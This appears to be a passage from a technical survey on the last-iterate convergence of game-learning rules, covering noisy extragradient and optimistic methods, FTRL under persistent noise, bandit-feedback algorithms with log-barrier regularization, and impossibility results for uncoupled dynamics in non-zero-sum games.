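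Hsieh and colleagues tested EG on the xy game with Gaussian noise. Play kept cycling when both steps were 1/t^0.6, but converged with gamma = 1/t^0.1 and eta = 1/t^0.9. In 50 × 50 bilinear games, play converged faster when gamma shrank more slowly relative to eta. A tuned gradient rule with a fading anchor was much slower in these games than EG with constant gamma and eta of order 1/t.

### The optimistic version

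OGDA can use the same separation. In Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback*, the players play

w_t = z_t - gamma·g_(t-1),

and then update z_(t+1) = z_t - eta·g_t, where g_t is the noisy gradient at w_t.

Noise affects the profile played, w, more than the profile in memory, z. In the xy game, the expected squared distance of z from equilibrium levels off at about eta·s²/(2·gamma), but w also contains the noise of the last gradient, multiplied by gamma. With eta = 0.004 and gamma = 0.1, the expected squared distance is about 0.02·s² for z and 0.03·s² for w. Raising gamma to 0.5 lowers it to 0.004·s² for z but raises it to about 0.34·s² for w. A program can report z, but real players play w, so gamma must shrink as well if their play is to converge.

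The 2022 paper proves that z converges with probability one when eta shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t and gamma shrinks more slowly, for instance like 1/t^(1/4) up to logarithms. The profiles played also converge if the noise has a bounded fourth moment. These theorems and those of the 2020 paper cover unconstrained games.

If all players use this rule, each player's regret is of order √T up to logarithms. But against arbitrary opponents it may grow linearly, because gradients enter with ever smaller weights and early mistakes persist. A variant that weights all past gradients equally guarantees regret of order √T even against such opponents, with gamma and eta both of order 1/√t. The paper leaves open whether play converges under this variant when the noise has constant size.

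### Noise that vanishes with the gradient

The noise so far has been additive, meaning that its size is constant. Multiplicative noise is proportional to the gradient, so in an unconstrained game it disappears at equilibrium. It arises, for example, when only a random subset of the players updates in each round.

The 2022 paper gives an example in which each round's payoff is 3xy or -xy with equal probability, so the mean is xy. OGDA diverges in this example whether its steps are constant or shrinking. Making the trial step ten times as long as the real one stabilizes play.

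EG has the same problem if the two gradients come from independent draws. One round multiplies the expected squared distance by

1 - 2·eta·gamma + 5·eta² + 25·eta²·gamma².

With gamma = eta this is 1 + 3·eta² + 25·eta⁴, so the distance grows for every step size. With eta = 0.05 and gamma = 0.5 it is about 0.978, and the distance shrinks to zero. The 2022 paper proves that constant steps with a large enough ratio of gamma to eta give convergence and bounded regret under multiplicative noise in every unconstrained monotone game with smooth, convex losses.

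A program can also use the same draw for both gradients. In this example, that changes the factor for ordinary EG to 1 - 5·eta² + 41·eta⁴, so play converges for eta below about 0.35. Sharing the draw does not lower the floor caused by additive noise in the xy game.

Minibatch noise vanishes only if all samples have the same equilibrium, which is unusual. In a finite game, an error E in the sampled payoff matrix adds Ey to the row player's gradient, and the column player's strategy y is never zero because its entries sum to 1. Additive noise is therefore the safe assumption.

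If the type of noise is unknown, players can set both steps from the gradients they have seen. In the 2022 paper's adaptive version, eta falls as the inverse square root of the sum of squared gradients and squared movements, while gamma falls with a lower power, 1/2 - q. Under multiplicative noise the sums stay finite, so the steps level off. A smaller q lowers the regret against arbitrary opponents, which is of order T^(1/2 + q), but it worsens the bound for joint play under multiplicative noise, which grows like exp(1/(2q)). This factor is about 7 at q = 1/4, the largest value allowed, and 22,000 at q = 0.05.

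### How persistent noise drives FTRL to pure strategies

In continuous time, plain gradient play without noise circles the equilibrium of the xy game forever, so adding noise shows the effect of noise alone. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) show in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* that under constant noise, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium grows in proportion to time. The expected time for play to get closer to the equilibrium than it started is infinite. In a strongly monotone game, by contrast, play eventually spends most of its time near the equilibrium, at a distance that depends on the noise.

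Play on the simplex cannot escape to infinity, but noise still pushes it toward the boundary. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) prove that under persistent noise, every FTRL player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, in every finite game and at any noise level. If play converges, its limit is a pure equilibrium, so play cannot converge in matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

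The simplest case is a player with two actions that do equally well on average. Under MWU, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is a running total of noise, so it spreads out like a random walk. Suppose the noise in the loss difference has a standard deviation of 1 per round and eta is 0.1. After 10,000 rounds, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 10, and there is about a 65% chance that one action has a probability above 0.99. After a million rounds, this chance is 96%.

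The theorem assumes that players follow plain FTRL in continuous time, and that the noise does not fade and disturbs every comparison between actions. The regularizer must also be infinitely steep at probability zero, which is true of entropy and the log-barrier but not of squared length. The result about limits also excludes the log-barrier. The theorem does not cover shrinking steps, which can keep the running total of noise bounded.

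In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, Cauvin and colleagues show that play leaves any closed region inside the simplex in finite expected time and takes infinite expected time to return. But no proper face of the strategy space attracts play permanently, so players keep switching between nearly pure strategies.

Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, found a similar result in discrete time. Each player uses a fixed step size and sees the loss of every action against the opponent's sampled action. When two players use MWU, their strategies are almost always close to pure in the long run.

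A pull towards a reference strategy prevents this. With the entropy pull of the previous section, the player in the example shrinks its log ratio by a fraction of about eta·tau per round, which limits the variance of the log ratio to about eta/(2·tau). At eta = tau = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.7, so the player's probabilities are typically between 0.33 and 0.67.

### How the regularizer changes the effect of noise

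How fast the last iterate converges also depends on how the divergence used in the update grows near the equilibrium. If the equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5) and play is at (0.51, 0.49), the KL divergence and the squared distance are both 0.0002. With an equilibrium at (1, 0) and play at (0.99, 0.01), the squared distance is still 0.0002 but the KL divergence is 0.01. The ratio of KL divergence to squared distance grows without limit as play approaches the corner.

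In *The Last-Iterate Convergence Rate of Optimistic Mirror Descent in Stochastic Variational Inequalities*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2021) measure this by a number they call the Legendre exponent. It is zero if the divergence behaves like a squared distance and positive in cases like the second one. They study optimistic mirror descent, which includes OGDA and OMWU, with noisy gradients. The last iterate converges more slowly when the exponent is larger, and the best step-size schedule depends on the exponent.

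In a follow-up, *The rate of convergence of Bregman proximal methods*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2022) find that at equilibria on the boundary, methods with a zero exponent converge at a linear rate and the others generally do not. The exception is along sharp directions, where a player's payoff falls in proportion to the distance moved from equilibrium. Along these directions, entropy gives a linear rate and projection converges in finitely many steps. In a matrix game with a unique equilibrium, every unused action is strictly worse, so every direction towards an unused action is sharp.

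With constant steps, additive noise can reverse projected gradient's advantage over MWU, the entropic method, in sharp directions. Suppose one action loses 0.2 more than another on average, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, and eta is 0.1. MWU adds up the losses, so after 10,000 rounds the true difference contributes 2,000 to the total and the noise typically only 100, and the probability of the worse action goes to zero. Projected gradient discards the part of any step that would go past the corner, so a few unlucky readings bring the worse action back. Its probability stays at about 0.1 on average, or about 0.01 if eta is 0.01.

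Cauvin and colleagues' stability theorem is consistent with this. Under persistent noise, an equilibrium attracts nearby FTRL play exactly when it is strict, meaning that any player who alone changes action does worse.

### Fading pulls on the simplex

Most work on noisy play with constraints adds a regularizing term. Zheng and colleagues run EG and OGDA with one common step size on a game with a quadratic penalty of strength tau. A rough calculation gives their rate. Noise keeps the squared distance to the penalized equilibrium at order eta·s²/tau, and the penalty shifts that equilibrium, which adds a gap of order tau. The effect of the starting point fades within T rounds only if eta is at least of order 1/(tau·T), and at the smallest such eta the remaining distance is of order s/(tau·√T). The two errors balance at tau = T^(-1/4), so the gap is of order T^(-1/4).

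This version requires knowing T in advance. If tau and eta instead shrink during play, their analysis gives an any-time rate of only t^(-1/5), because the iterates must also track the regularized equilibrium as it moves.

With a moving reference, the strong pull also keeps the noise floor low for a given step size. But the rates Abe and colleagues proved for such rules are slower, at about T^(-1/10) and later T^(-1/7).

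Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, removed the difference between the known-horizon and any-time rates. Their rule is the anchored gradient descent of the previous section with noisy gradients and faster-shrinking steps. If the noise is additive with bounded variance, the step size is 1/(L·(t + 2)^(3/4)). The proof shows that the noisy run stays close to a hypothetical noiseless run of the same rule. The bound on the expected gap is of order t^(-1/4) in every round t. Reducing that bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for the average iterate's 1/√T bound.

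### Choosing with minibatch gradients

If a moderate error is acceptable, constant steps are the simplest choice, with gamma around 0.5/L and a much smaller eta. When progress stops, halving eta roughly halves the floor on the squared distance and doubles the number of rounds needed to approach it. Shrinking steps remove the floor, but late in the run, play corrects any remaining error slowly.

Larger batches lower the noise directly. A batch of 100 samples divides s² by 100 but takes 100 times as much computation per gradient. In the xy game, EG with eta = 0.5 needs batches of about 130 to match the error floor reached with gamma = 0.5 and eta = 0.01. It then halves the excess error in about 3 rounds instead of 70, but uses roughly 900 sampled gradients instead of 140. Batches therefore make sense mainly if the hardware can process them in parallel. The batches must keep growing for this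 approach to converge fully.

Variance reduction reuses old gradients. Kim and Alacaoglu combine anchoring with an estimator called STORM, which replaces the noisy gradient by

v_t = g(z_t) + (1 - alpha_t)·(v_(t-1) - g(z_(t-1))), with alpha_t = 1/(t + 1).

Both values of g come from the same new sample. If the two profiles are close, most of the sample's noise cancels in the difference, so v_t tracks the change in the gradient while the errors in old estimates fade. The expected tangent residual then falls like 1/√t, but each round requires two gradients. On a 50 × 50 random matrix game with sampled rows and columns, this version did better than all the single-sample rules tested.

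The constants in the theorem are too conservative to use unchanged. The first step size is at most 1/(128·Λ), where Λ bounds how fast the sampled gradients change. For Λ = 1 and a starting distance of 1, the bound guarantees a residual of 0.01 only after more than a trillion rounds. The method also requires evaluating the same sample at two profiles, which a program can do with a stored data set but players cannot do if they see each random outcome only once.

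## When players see only their own payoffs

Under bandit feedback, a player learns only about the action it took, whereas a noisy gradient gives it information about every action. In each round, both players choose mixed strategies, draw one action each and see the resulting loss, which the row player tries to minimize and the column player tries to maximize. The loss is between 0 and 1 and may itself be random. Neither player sees the other's action or strategy. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proved the first last-iterate convergence rate for this setting, and later work has improved it considerably.

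### Estimating the losses of all actions

Gradient and multiplicative rules need a loss for every action. Importance weighting estimates them all from a single observation. If a player with strategy x takes action a and loses ℓ, the estimate is

ĝ(a) = ℓ/x(a), and ĝ(i) = 0 for every other action i.

Dividing by x(a) makes up for the rounds in which the player does not take action a. For example, suppose the row player in matching pennies loses 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and shows heads with probability 0.7, while the column player shows heads with probability 0.6. The row player's estimate of the loss from heads is 1/0.7 with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.6, the true expected loss from heads.

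The problem with this estimate is its variance. Its mean square equals the mean square of the loss, divided by x(a), so it grows without limit as x(a) goes to zero. If the row player shows heads only 1% of the time, the estimate is 0 in 99.4% of rounds and 100 in the rest. Its standard deviation is 7.7, and it takes about 6,000 rounds to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.1. In many equilibria, players never use some actions, so the estimates for those actions get noisier as play converges.

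One remedy is to add a small number to the denominator, which caps the estimate but makes it too low on average. In this example, adding 0.01 halves the largest estimate to 50 but also halves the mean to 0.3.

### Every round, not most rounds

A player can explore often and still have low regret. Taking bad actions in 1% of rounds adds at most 0.01 to its average loss. Standard bandit rules have regret of order √T, so the gap of the average profile shrinks at a rate of 1/√T.

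A last-iterate guarantee also covers the rounds in which players explore. Hait and colleagues cite the upper confidence bound rule, a classic method for one player choosing among actions with unknown losses. It has optimal regret, but it occasionally returns to bad actions, and its last iterate provably does not converge. Players can instead explore a little in every round, but then they learn less from each one.

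Learning is harder in a game than for a single player because how much a player can learn depends on the opponent's strategy. An opponent at equilibrium may make all the player's actions equally good.

### Two games that are hard to tell apart

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, use this difficulty to prove a lower bound. Their games have a loss matrix with rows

(2/3 - ε, 1/3 + ε) and (1/3, 2/3),

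where each entry is the probability that the row player loses 1 and not 0. The column player's only equilibrium strategy is to choose each action half the time, whatever ε is. The row player's depends on ε. It chooses the first action with probability 0.588 if ε = 0.05 and 0.435 if ε = -0.05. Any single strategy for the row player has a gap of at least 0.025 in one of these two games, so the row player has to find out which game it is in.

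If the column player chooses its first action with probability 1/2 + δ, the row player's first action loses on average

1/2 + δ/3 - 2δε,

and its second action loses 1/2 - δ/3. Only the term 2δε reveals anything about ε, and it vanishes when the column player is at equilibrium. The two columns shift the first action's loss in opposite directions, and an even mixture cancels the shifts.

The table shows how many observations of the first action the row player needs to distinguish ε = 0.05 from ε = -0.05. Here, "distinguish" means that the standard error equals the difference in average loss.

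| Column player's chance of its first action | Difference in average loss | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | about 22 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | about 620 |
| 0.51 | 0.002 | about 62,500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |

The column player therefore faces a trade-off. Its deviation δ adds at least |δ|/3 to the gap, but a smaller deviation slows the row player's learning. Suppose the deviation shrinks like t^(-a). Each round provides information of order (δε)², so T rounds provide about ε²·T^(1 - 2a) for a below 1/2. The row player can detect ε only once this total reaches a constant, so it cannot detect an ε smaller than about T^(a - 1/2). The gap is then of the order of the larger of T^(-a) and T^(a - 1/2). This is smallest at a = 1/4, where both terms are T^(-1/4).

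After 100 million rounds, ignoring constants, with a = 1/4 the column player deviates by 0.01 and the row player cannot detect an ε below 0.01. With a = 0.1 the column player still deviates by 0.16, and with a = 0.4 the row player cannot detect an ε below 0.16.

### Why the expected gap can fall faster

The column player can also deviate a lot in a few rounds and not at all in the others. If both players explore with probability t^(-1/3), exploration adds about t^(-1/3) to the expected gap. By round T they have explored about T^(2/3) times, which is enough to estimate a strategy to within T^(-1/3). The two errors again shrink at the same rate, which is faster than before.

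Rare large deviations count for more when the gap is squared. Exploring with probability t^(-1/2) adds t^(-1/2) to the mean squared gap, and so adds t^(-1/4) to the root mean squared gap. About √T exploratory rounds also give an accuracy of T^(-1/4). A guarantee that covers every round with high probability rules out rare large deviations, so the first calculation applies.

Fiegel and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate is t^(-1/3) for the expected gap and t^(-1/4) for the root mean square gap. The limit for high-probability guarantees is also t^(-1/4). All three are slower than the t^(-1/2) rate available for the average profile.

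The proof assumes that nobody observes the column player's actions, but it allows the two players to share random numbers. Its constants are tiny. The bound on the root mean square gap, for example, is t^(-1/4)/236, or about 0.00004 after 100 million rounds. The ε that makes the game hardest shrinks as T grows, so play in a fixed game can converge faster. For games with a unique pure equilibrium, Hait and colleagues cite a t^(-1/2) rate whose constants depend on the game and can be arbitrarily large.

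The 2025 paper reaches the optimal rates with a simple rule. In exploration rounds, both players run one step of a standard bandit algorithm. In all other rounds, each plays the average of the strategies their algorithm has produced so far. By t = 1,000,000, the version for the expected gap has explored about 15,000 times and at that point explores in 1% of rounds. The players must explore in the same rounds, which they arrange by sharing one random number at the start. They must also be able to average their strategies.

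### From t^(-1/8) to t^(-1/4)

The 2023 method of Cai and colleagues does not require the players to share a random number. In round t, it uses multiplicative weights with entropy regularization of strength t^(-1/8) and a step size of t^(-5/8). To control the variance, the players add t^(-3/8) to the denominator of the loss estimate and keep every probability above 1/(d·t²), where d is the number of actions.

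The resulting bias limits the convergence rate. It pushes play away from the regularized equilibrium with a strength of about t^(-3/8), while the pull back toward the equilibrium has strength t^(-1/8), so the KL divergence settles at about their ratio, t^(-1/4). The gap can be as large as the square root of this divergence, which gives the high-probability rate of t^(-1/8). The rate for the expected gap is t^(-1/6).

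In 2025, Cai and colleagues improved the high-probability rate to t^(-1/5) with A2L, their running-average method. In update n, A2L multiplies estimation errors by n, so the players hold their strategies fixed for about d·n⁴ rounds to collect data. They mix in uniform exploration with weight 1/n, so each action gets about n³ samples and its estimated loss has an error of about n^(-3/2). After multiplication by n, the error in the recovered loss is about n^(-1/2).

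The proof depends only on the sum of the squared errors, which grows like log n. After n updates, the gap is about 1/n and the players have used about d·n⁵ rounds, which gives a rate of t^(-1/5) in the number of rounds t.

*The Harder Path* also gives a regularized method that does not average strategies. It uses unbiased importance-weighted estimates and fixes the strength of its entropy regularization at order T^(-1/4), where T is the planned last round. For two players with 10 actions each, its bound guarantees a root mean square gap of at most 0.1 after about 1.4 billion rounds. The bound is useful only near round T. Ignoring constants, for T = 100 million it is 0.01 in the last round but does not limit the gap in the first 10,000 rounds.

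The 2025 paper could not prove that weakening the regularization during the run would fix this. When an equilibrium strategy lies on the boundary of the simplex, the regularized equilibrium sometimes approaches it too slowly.

### Log-barrier mirror descent

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, solved this problem. Their method reaches t^(-1/4), up to a logarithm, in every round with high probability, and the players need neither a shared random number nor a planned last round. The log-barrier is the regularizer

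R(x) = -(log x(1) + ... + log x(d)),

which goes to infinity as any probability goes to zero. In each round, a player draws an action, forms the importance-weighted estimate ĝ and updates every probability by

1/x_new(i) = (1 - eta·tau)/x(i) + eta·ĝ(i) + c,

where the number c makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The step size eta shrinks like t^(-3/4), and the strength of the regularization, tau, shrinks like t^(-1/4) up to a logarithm.

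**Rare actions.** Suppose a player takes an action that has probability x = 0.01 and loses 1, so the estimated loss is ĝ = 1/0.01 = 100. With eta = 0.1 and tau = 0, the log-barrier raises 1/x from 100 to about 110, so the probability falls to about 0.0091. Multiplicative weights would multiply the original 0.01 by exp(-10), which makes the probability less than one in a million. Under the log-barrier, one observation changes an action's probability by at most a fraction of about eta, however rare the action is. The estimate's variance still explodes as the action becomes rarer, but this is harmless, and the unbiased estimate needs no correction.

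In the regularized game, exploring a suboptimal action adds at most tau to the player's expected loss, because an action that loses Δ more than the best one keeps a probability of at most tau/Δ. At tau = 0.001, an action that is worse by 0.5 gets a probability of about 0.002, and one that is worse by 0.01 gets about 0.09. Players therefore explore actions that look nearly optimal far more than those that look bad.

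The proof tracks the size of the regularized operator F_tau at the current profile, ignoring the part that cannot move play within the simplex, so it does not have to follow the regularized equilibrium as it moves. A simplified calculation without constraints gives the exponents in the convergence rate. Each round removes a fraction of about 2·eta·tau = 2/t of the squared size, while noise adds an amount of order eta², or t^(-3/2). These balance when the squared size is of order t^(-1/2), so the size is of order t^(-1/4). The regularization error, tau, is of the same order.

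Turning this calculation into a proof takes much more work, because the log-barrier measures distances differently at every profile. The paper does not give explicit constants, although it conjectures that they are reasonable in practice. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* derives one valid set of constants and obtains a bound of order d²·t^(-1/4). With those constants and 99% confidence, the bound for a two-by-two game gives no guarantee for the first 10^40 rounds, so the theorem establishes the rate but does not help in choosing how many rounds to run.

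Whether other regularizers or an optimistic version would also work is still open.

### When players see the exact value of a mixed strategy

Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(-1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, prove the same high-probability rate for any closed, bounded, convex strategy sets. But their players choose points x and y and observe x'Ay exactly. In a matrix game, the players would see the expected loss of their two mixed strategies, not the loss from one pair of sampled actions. Maiti and colleagues say that results for the two kinds of feedback are not directly comparable.

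Exact values allow very small experiments. In matching pennies with losses of 1 and -1, suppose the players' chances of heads are 0.7 and 0.6, so the row player observes 0.08. If it moves 1% of the way towards always showing heads, it observes 0.0812. The loss of heads is then

(0.0812 - 0.99 × 0.08)/0.01 = 0.2.

The method uses this idea inside the running-average approach. In update n, each player plays its average about half the time and otherwise mixes in an exploratory strategy with weight 1/n². The noise comes only from the opponent's exploration, which is equally small, so dividing by the weight does not make the noise too large. About n³ rounds per update are then enough, rather than n⁴, which improves the convergence rate from t^(-1/5) to t^(-1/4).

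A player who sees only sampled losses cannot do this. The losses in the example would be 1 or -1 in both kinds of round, and dividing by 0.01 would multiply their noise by 100, hiding the difference. The lower bound in *The Harder Path* also relies on noise in each observation, so it does not show that t^(-1/4) is optimal when players see exact values.

### Seeing the opponent's action

If the row player in the two hard games sees which column each loss comes from, the shifts no longer cancel. About 22 observations of its first action are then enough to distinguish ε = 0.05 from ε = -0.05, even if the column player is exactly at equilibrium. More generally, players who see the opponent's action can estimate each entry of the matrix separately, and the t^(-1/4) lower bound no longer applies.

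The players still have to explore well. Hait and colleagues analyse a simple rule that solves the estimated game and mixes uniform exploration into the solution. If the solution uses neither action in a pair, the players see that pair only when both explore at once. If each explores with probability e, they see a given pair of this kind with probability e²/d², and after t rounds its estimate has an error of about d/(e·√t). This error equals e when e is √d·t^(-1/4), so the simple rule converges no faster in t than the best rule for players who do not see actions.

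Another natural idea, borrowed from single-player problems, is to discard options once they look clearly bad. It fails in games, as a three-by-three example shows. The matrix has rows

(0, -1, 0), (1, 0, -ε) and (0, ε, 0).

If both players take their third action, the gap is 2ε. Measuring this gap requires samples from the two profiles in which one player takes its third action and the other takes its second, but each of these profiles has a gap of 1 + ε. Players who discard these profiles early can never learn ε.

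Hait and colleagues divide the run into periods, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each period, both players estimate every matrix entry from the previous period's data, add a log-barrier of strength gamma for each player, and solve the resulting game. They play the solution (x, y) for the whole period, so they update only about log t times in t rounds. Both have the same data, so they can compute the same solution without communicating.

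In the estimated game, the gap from deviating to row action i and column action j is at most

2d·gamma - gamma/x(i) - gamma/y(j).

Rarer actions look less attractive as deviations. This offsets the scarcity of data on them, because the error in an action's estimated payoff grows only like the inverse square root of its probability. With gamma of order d/√t, the remaining gap is of order d²/√t, up to logarithmic factors, in every round with high probability. The hardest part of the proof shows that no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 16d from one period to the next, so old data remain useful.

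**An average with adaptive weights.** *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* improves the bound to √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors. This is optimal in both d and t because, if all columns are identical, the row player faces a single-player problem, where finding an action within ε of the best takes on the order of d/ε² observations.

The method runs hidden learners, averages their strategies with a reliable starting pair, and plays the result. The row player needs losses against the column player's hidden strategy v, but observes losses against the played strategy y. The row player sees the column player's action j, so it can correct for this by multiplying the loss by v(j)/y(j). This ratio can be large, which would bring back the variance problem, so two changes to the usual update control it.

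- The players give a hidden strategy less weight in the average when it strongly favours actions they rarely play.
- The exponential update includes a factor that reduces the hidden probability of such actions.

If the gap is at most e when a phase starts, it stays below 5e/4 during the phase and is at most e/2 at the end. Time and memory per round grow only in proportion to d, and the players never have to solve a game.

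The constants are again large, and here they determine how long the algorithm runs. With 10 actions per player, payoffs between -1 and 1, and 99% confidence, the phases needed to guarantee a gap of 0.1 take more than 30 billion rounds. Play may get that close much sooner, but someone using the method would probably want shorter phases than the theorem requires.

### Rounds needed for a gap of 0.1

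The table gives the number of rounds at which each rate reaches 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column also accounts for the number of actions, set at 10 per player.

| Method | Guarantee | Rate in t | Rounds from the rate alone | Rounds with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | High probability | t^(-1/8) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | Expected gap | t^(-1/6) | 1 million | 1 billion |
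| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | High probability | t^(-1/5) | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | High probability | t^(-1/4) | 10,000 | 1 trillion |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025, with a shared random number | Expected gap | t^(-1/3) | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Hait and colleagues, opponent's action seen | High probability | t^(-1/2) | 100 | 1 million |
| *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence*, opponent's action seen | High probability | t^(-1/2) | 100 | 1,000 |
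| Average of a standard bandit rule | Average profile only | t^(-1/2) | 100 | 1,000 |

Which method has the smaller bound depends on the number of actions. The log-barrier method has a better rate than the running-average method of 2025, but for 10 actions its known bound is smaller only at gaps below about 10^-7. The factor of d² comes from one reading of the proof, and a sharper analysis might reduce it.

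Hait and colleagues tested their method on two security games, in which a defender patrols a seven-by-seven grid against several attackers. The games had 61 × 21 and 39 × 35 actions. Over 10 million rounds, the method had a smaller average gap across 10 runs than the simple exploration rule and four earlier methods, including the log-barrier method of 2026. For most methods, the measured convergence rate roughly matched the theory.

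The four earlier methods do not use the opponent's actions, so the comparison partly measures the value of that information. But the way players explore also matters, because the simple exploration rule uses the same actions and still did worse. When one program controls both players, recording the actions takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to accept the slower rates of players who cannot see them.

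## More than two players and games that are not zero-sum

The convergence guarantees so far mostly assume that the game is zero-sum, or at least monotone. Outside those classes, a learning rule can fail to converge even with arbitrarily small steps and exact gradients. Two theorems show that finding better rules would not fully solve this problem.

### A limit on uncoupled learning

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 by mismatching the second, the second by mismatching the third, and the third by mismatching the first. At the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

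Suppose an uncoupled rule converges in this game and in all games close to it. If the third player's reward for showing heads against the first player's tails rises from 1 to 1.04, the first player shows heads about 51% of the time at the new equilibrium, and the others still show heads half the time. The rule must leave the first player at 51% there. The first player's own payoffs have not changed, and its rule does not depend on the third player's payoffs, so it must also stay at 51% in the original game when the others are at one half.

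The same argument works for any probability near one half and for each player, so no player's strategy tends to return to the equilibrium by itself. The matrix of derivatives that describes play close to the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell require a form of convergence in which every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the eigenvalues sum to zero.

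The theorem does not assume that players are rational or try to improve their payoffs. But it covers only smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time, in which each player's movement depends on the current profile and its own payoffs. It shows that no single rule of this kind works for every game near Jordan's. It does not exclude convergence in special classes such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player can infer the other's payoffs from its own.

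*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember some past play can find equilibria, though such procedures are closer to a search than to a gradient rule. If the game has a pure equilibrium, remembering the last two rounds is enough.

### A topological obstruction

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem that covers any continuous, deterministic rule in which the next profile depends only on the current one. Players need not be uncoupled, so the theorem applies even if every player knows all the payoffs.

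The argument uses a 3 × 3 game whose equilibria form a closed loop of six straight edges. The strategy space has no hole, so if play from every starting point approached the loop in a stable way, it would continuously shrink the space onto the loop, which is topologically impossible. Play from some starting points must therefore go elsewhere.

Convergence in the strong sense used here requires that the equilibria be the only profiles to which play could return if it were repeatedly nudged by arbitrarily small amounts. A learning rule that converges from every starting point does not qualify if such nudges can make play drift around a loop.

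Almost any small change to the payoffs breaks up a loop of exact equilibria. But the obstruction also applies to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than some small ε by changing strategy. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues find that the obstruction holds in this game for ε up to about 0.09. For a smaller fixed ε, it also holds in every game close enough to this one.

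Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out how much the exact theorem depends on its assumptions. Under a weaker definition of convergence, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight toward it works in every game, but the players must find the equilibrium before taking the first step.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is unavoidable, in the sense that if a rule with quickly computable steps converged in all games, then P would equal PPAD, so there would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not prove the conjecture, because the rule might take exponentially many steps. They do prove a weaker result for rules that come with a quickly computable measure of progress.

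### Strict and mixed equilibria

Strict equilibria, where a player who changes action alone always gets a lower payoff, attract nearby play even under plain rules such as MWU. Suppose we change matching pennies so that both players win 1 if they match and lose 1 otherwise. If both show heads with probability 0.9, the expected payoff of heads is 1.6 higher than that of tails. Under MWU with eta = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of tails by exp(-0.16) or less, and after 100 rounds the probability of tails is below 10^-7. The incentive to play heads gets stronger as play approaches the equilibrium, so no extragradient or optimistic correction is necessary.

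At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses do equally well. The player's payoff gradient does not depend on its own strategy, so it does not push that strategy back toward equilibrium, just as in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues showed in 2020 that essentially no mixed equilibrium attracts all nearby play under FTRL. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022) cites this result and a 2021 result by Giannou and colleagues that FTRL converges only to strict equilibria.

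Optimism helps only with some mixed equilibria. Close to an equilibrium that uses every action, F is approximately a matrix times the deviation from equilibrium, and the eigenvalues λ of that matrix again sum to zero. If they are all imaginary, play circles the equilibrium, and the small inward pull of EG or OGDA is enough to make it converge. Otherwise, some λ has a negative real part, and play moves away from the equilibrium at a rate proportional to eta, while the correction from EG or OGDA is only of order eta².

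The table shows the growth per round in the worst direction at eta = 0.1. It includes a two-player game with three actions per player that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. The row player wins 1 if both players choose the same action, and the column player wins 1 if it chooses the action after the row player's in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 1. At the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3.

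| Game | Eigenvalues λ | GDA | EG or OGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy game, zero-sum | ±i | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| xy game, both players want xy to be large | ±1 | 1.100 | 1.110 |
| Jordan's three-player game | 1 and -0.5 ± 0.87i | 1.054 | 1.049 |
| Shapley's game | ±0.5 ± 0.87i | 1.054 | 1.049 |

In Jordan's and Shapley's games, one EG round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium along the escaping directions by 1 + eta + eta³ + eta⁴, which is above 1 for every step size. OGDA also moves away from the equilibrium for every step size.

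### Looking further ahead

Looking further ahead can stabilize play in Jordan's game. In continuous time, suppose players respond to their payoffs extrapolated h units of time into the future. The component along a direction with eigenvalue λ then shrinks if h plus the real part of 1/λ is positive. In a zero-sum game that real part is 0, so any h > 0 works. In Jordan's game it is -0.5, so h must exceed 0.5, but OGDA extrapolates only one round, or eta units of time.

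Players can estimate the trend by comparing their current payoffs with a running average. If the average covers about 0.1 units of time and h = 1, all deviations in Jordan's game shrink. Each player uses only its own payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled, but the running average is extra memory that the 2003 theorem does not allow.

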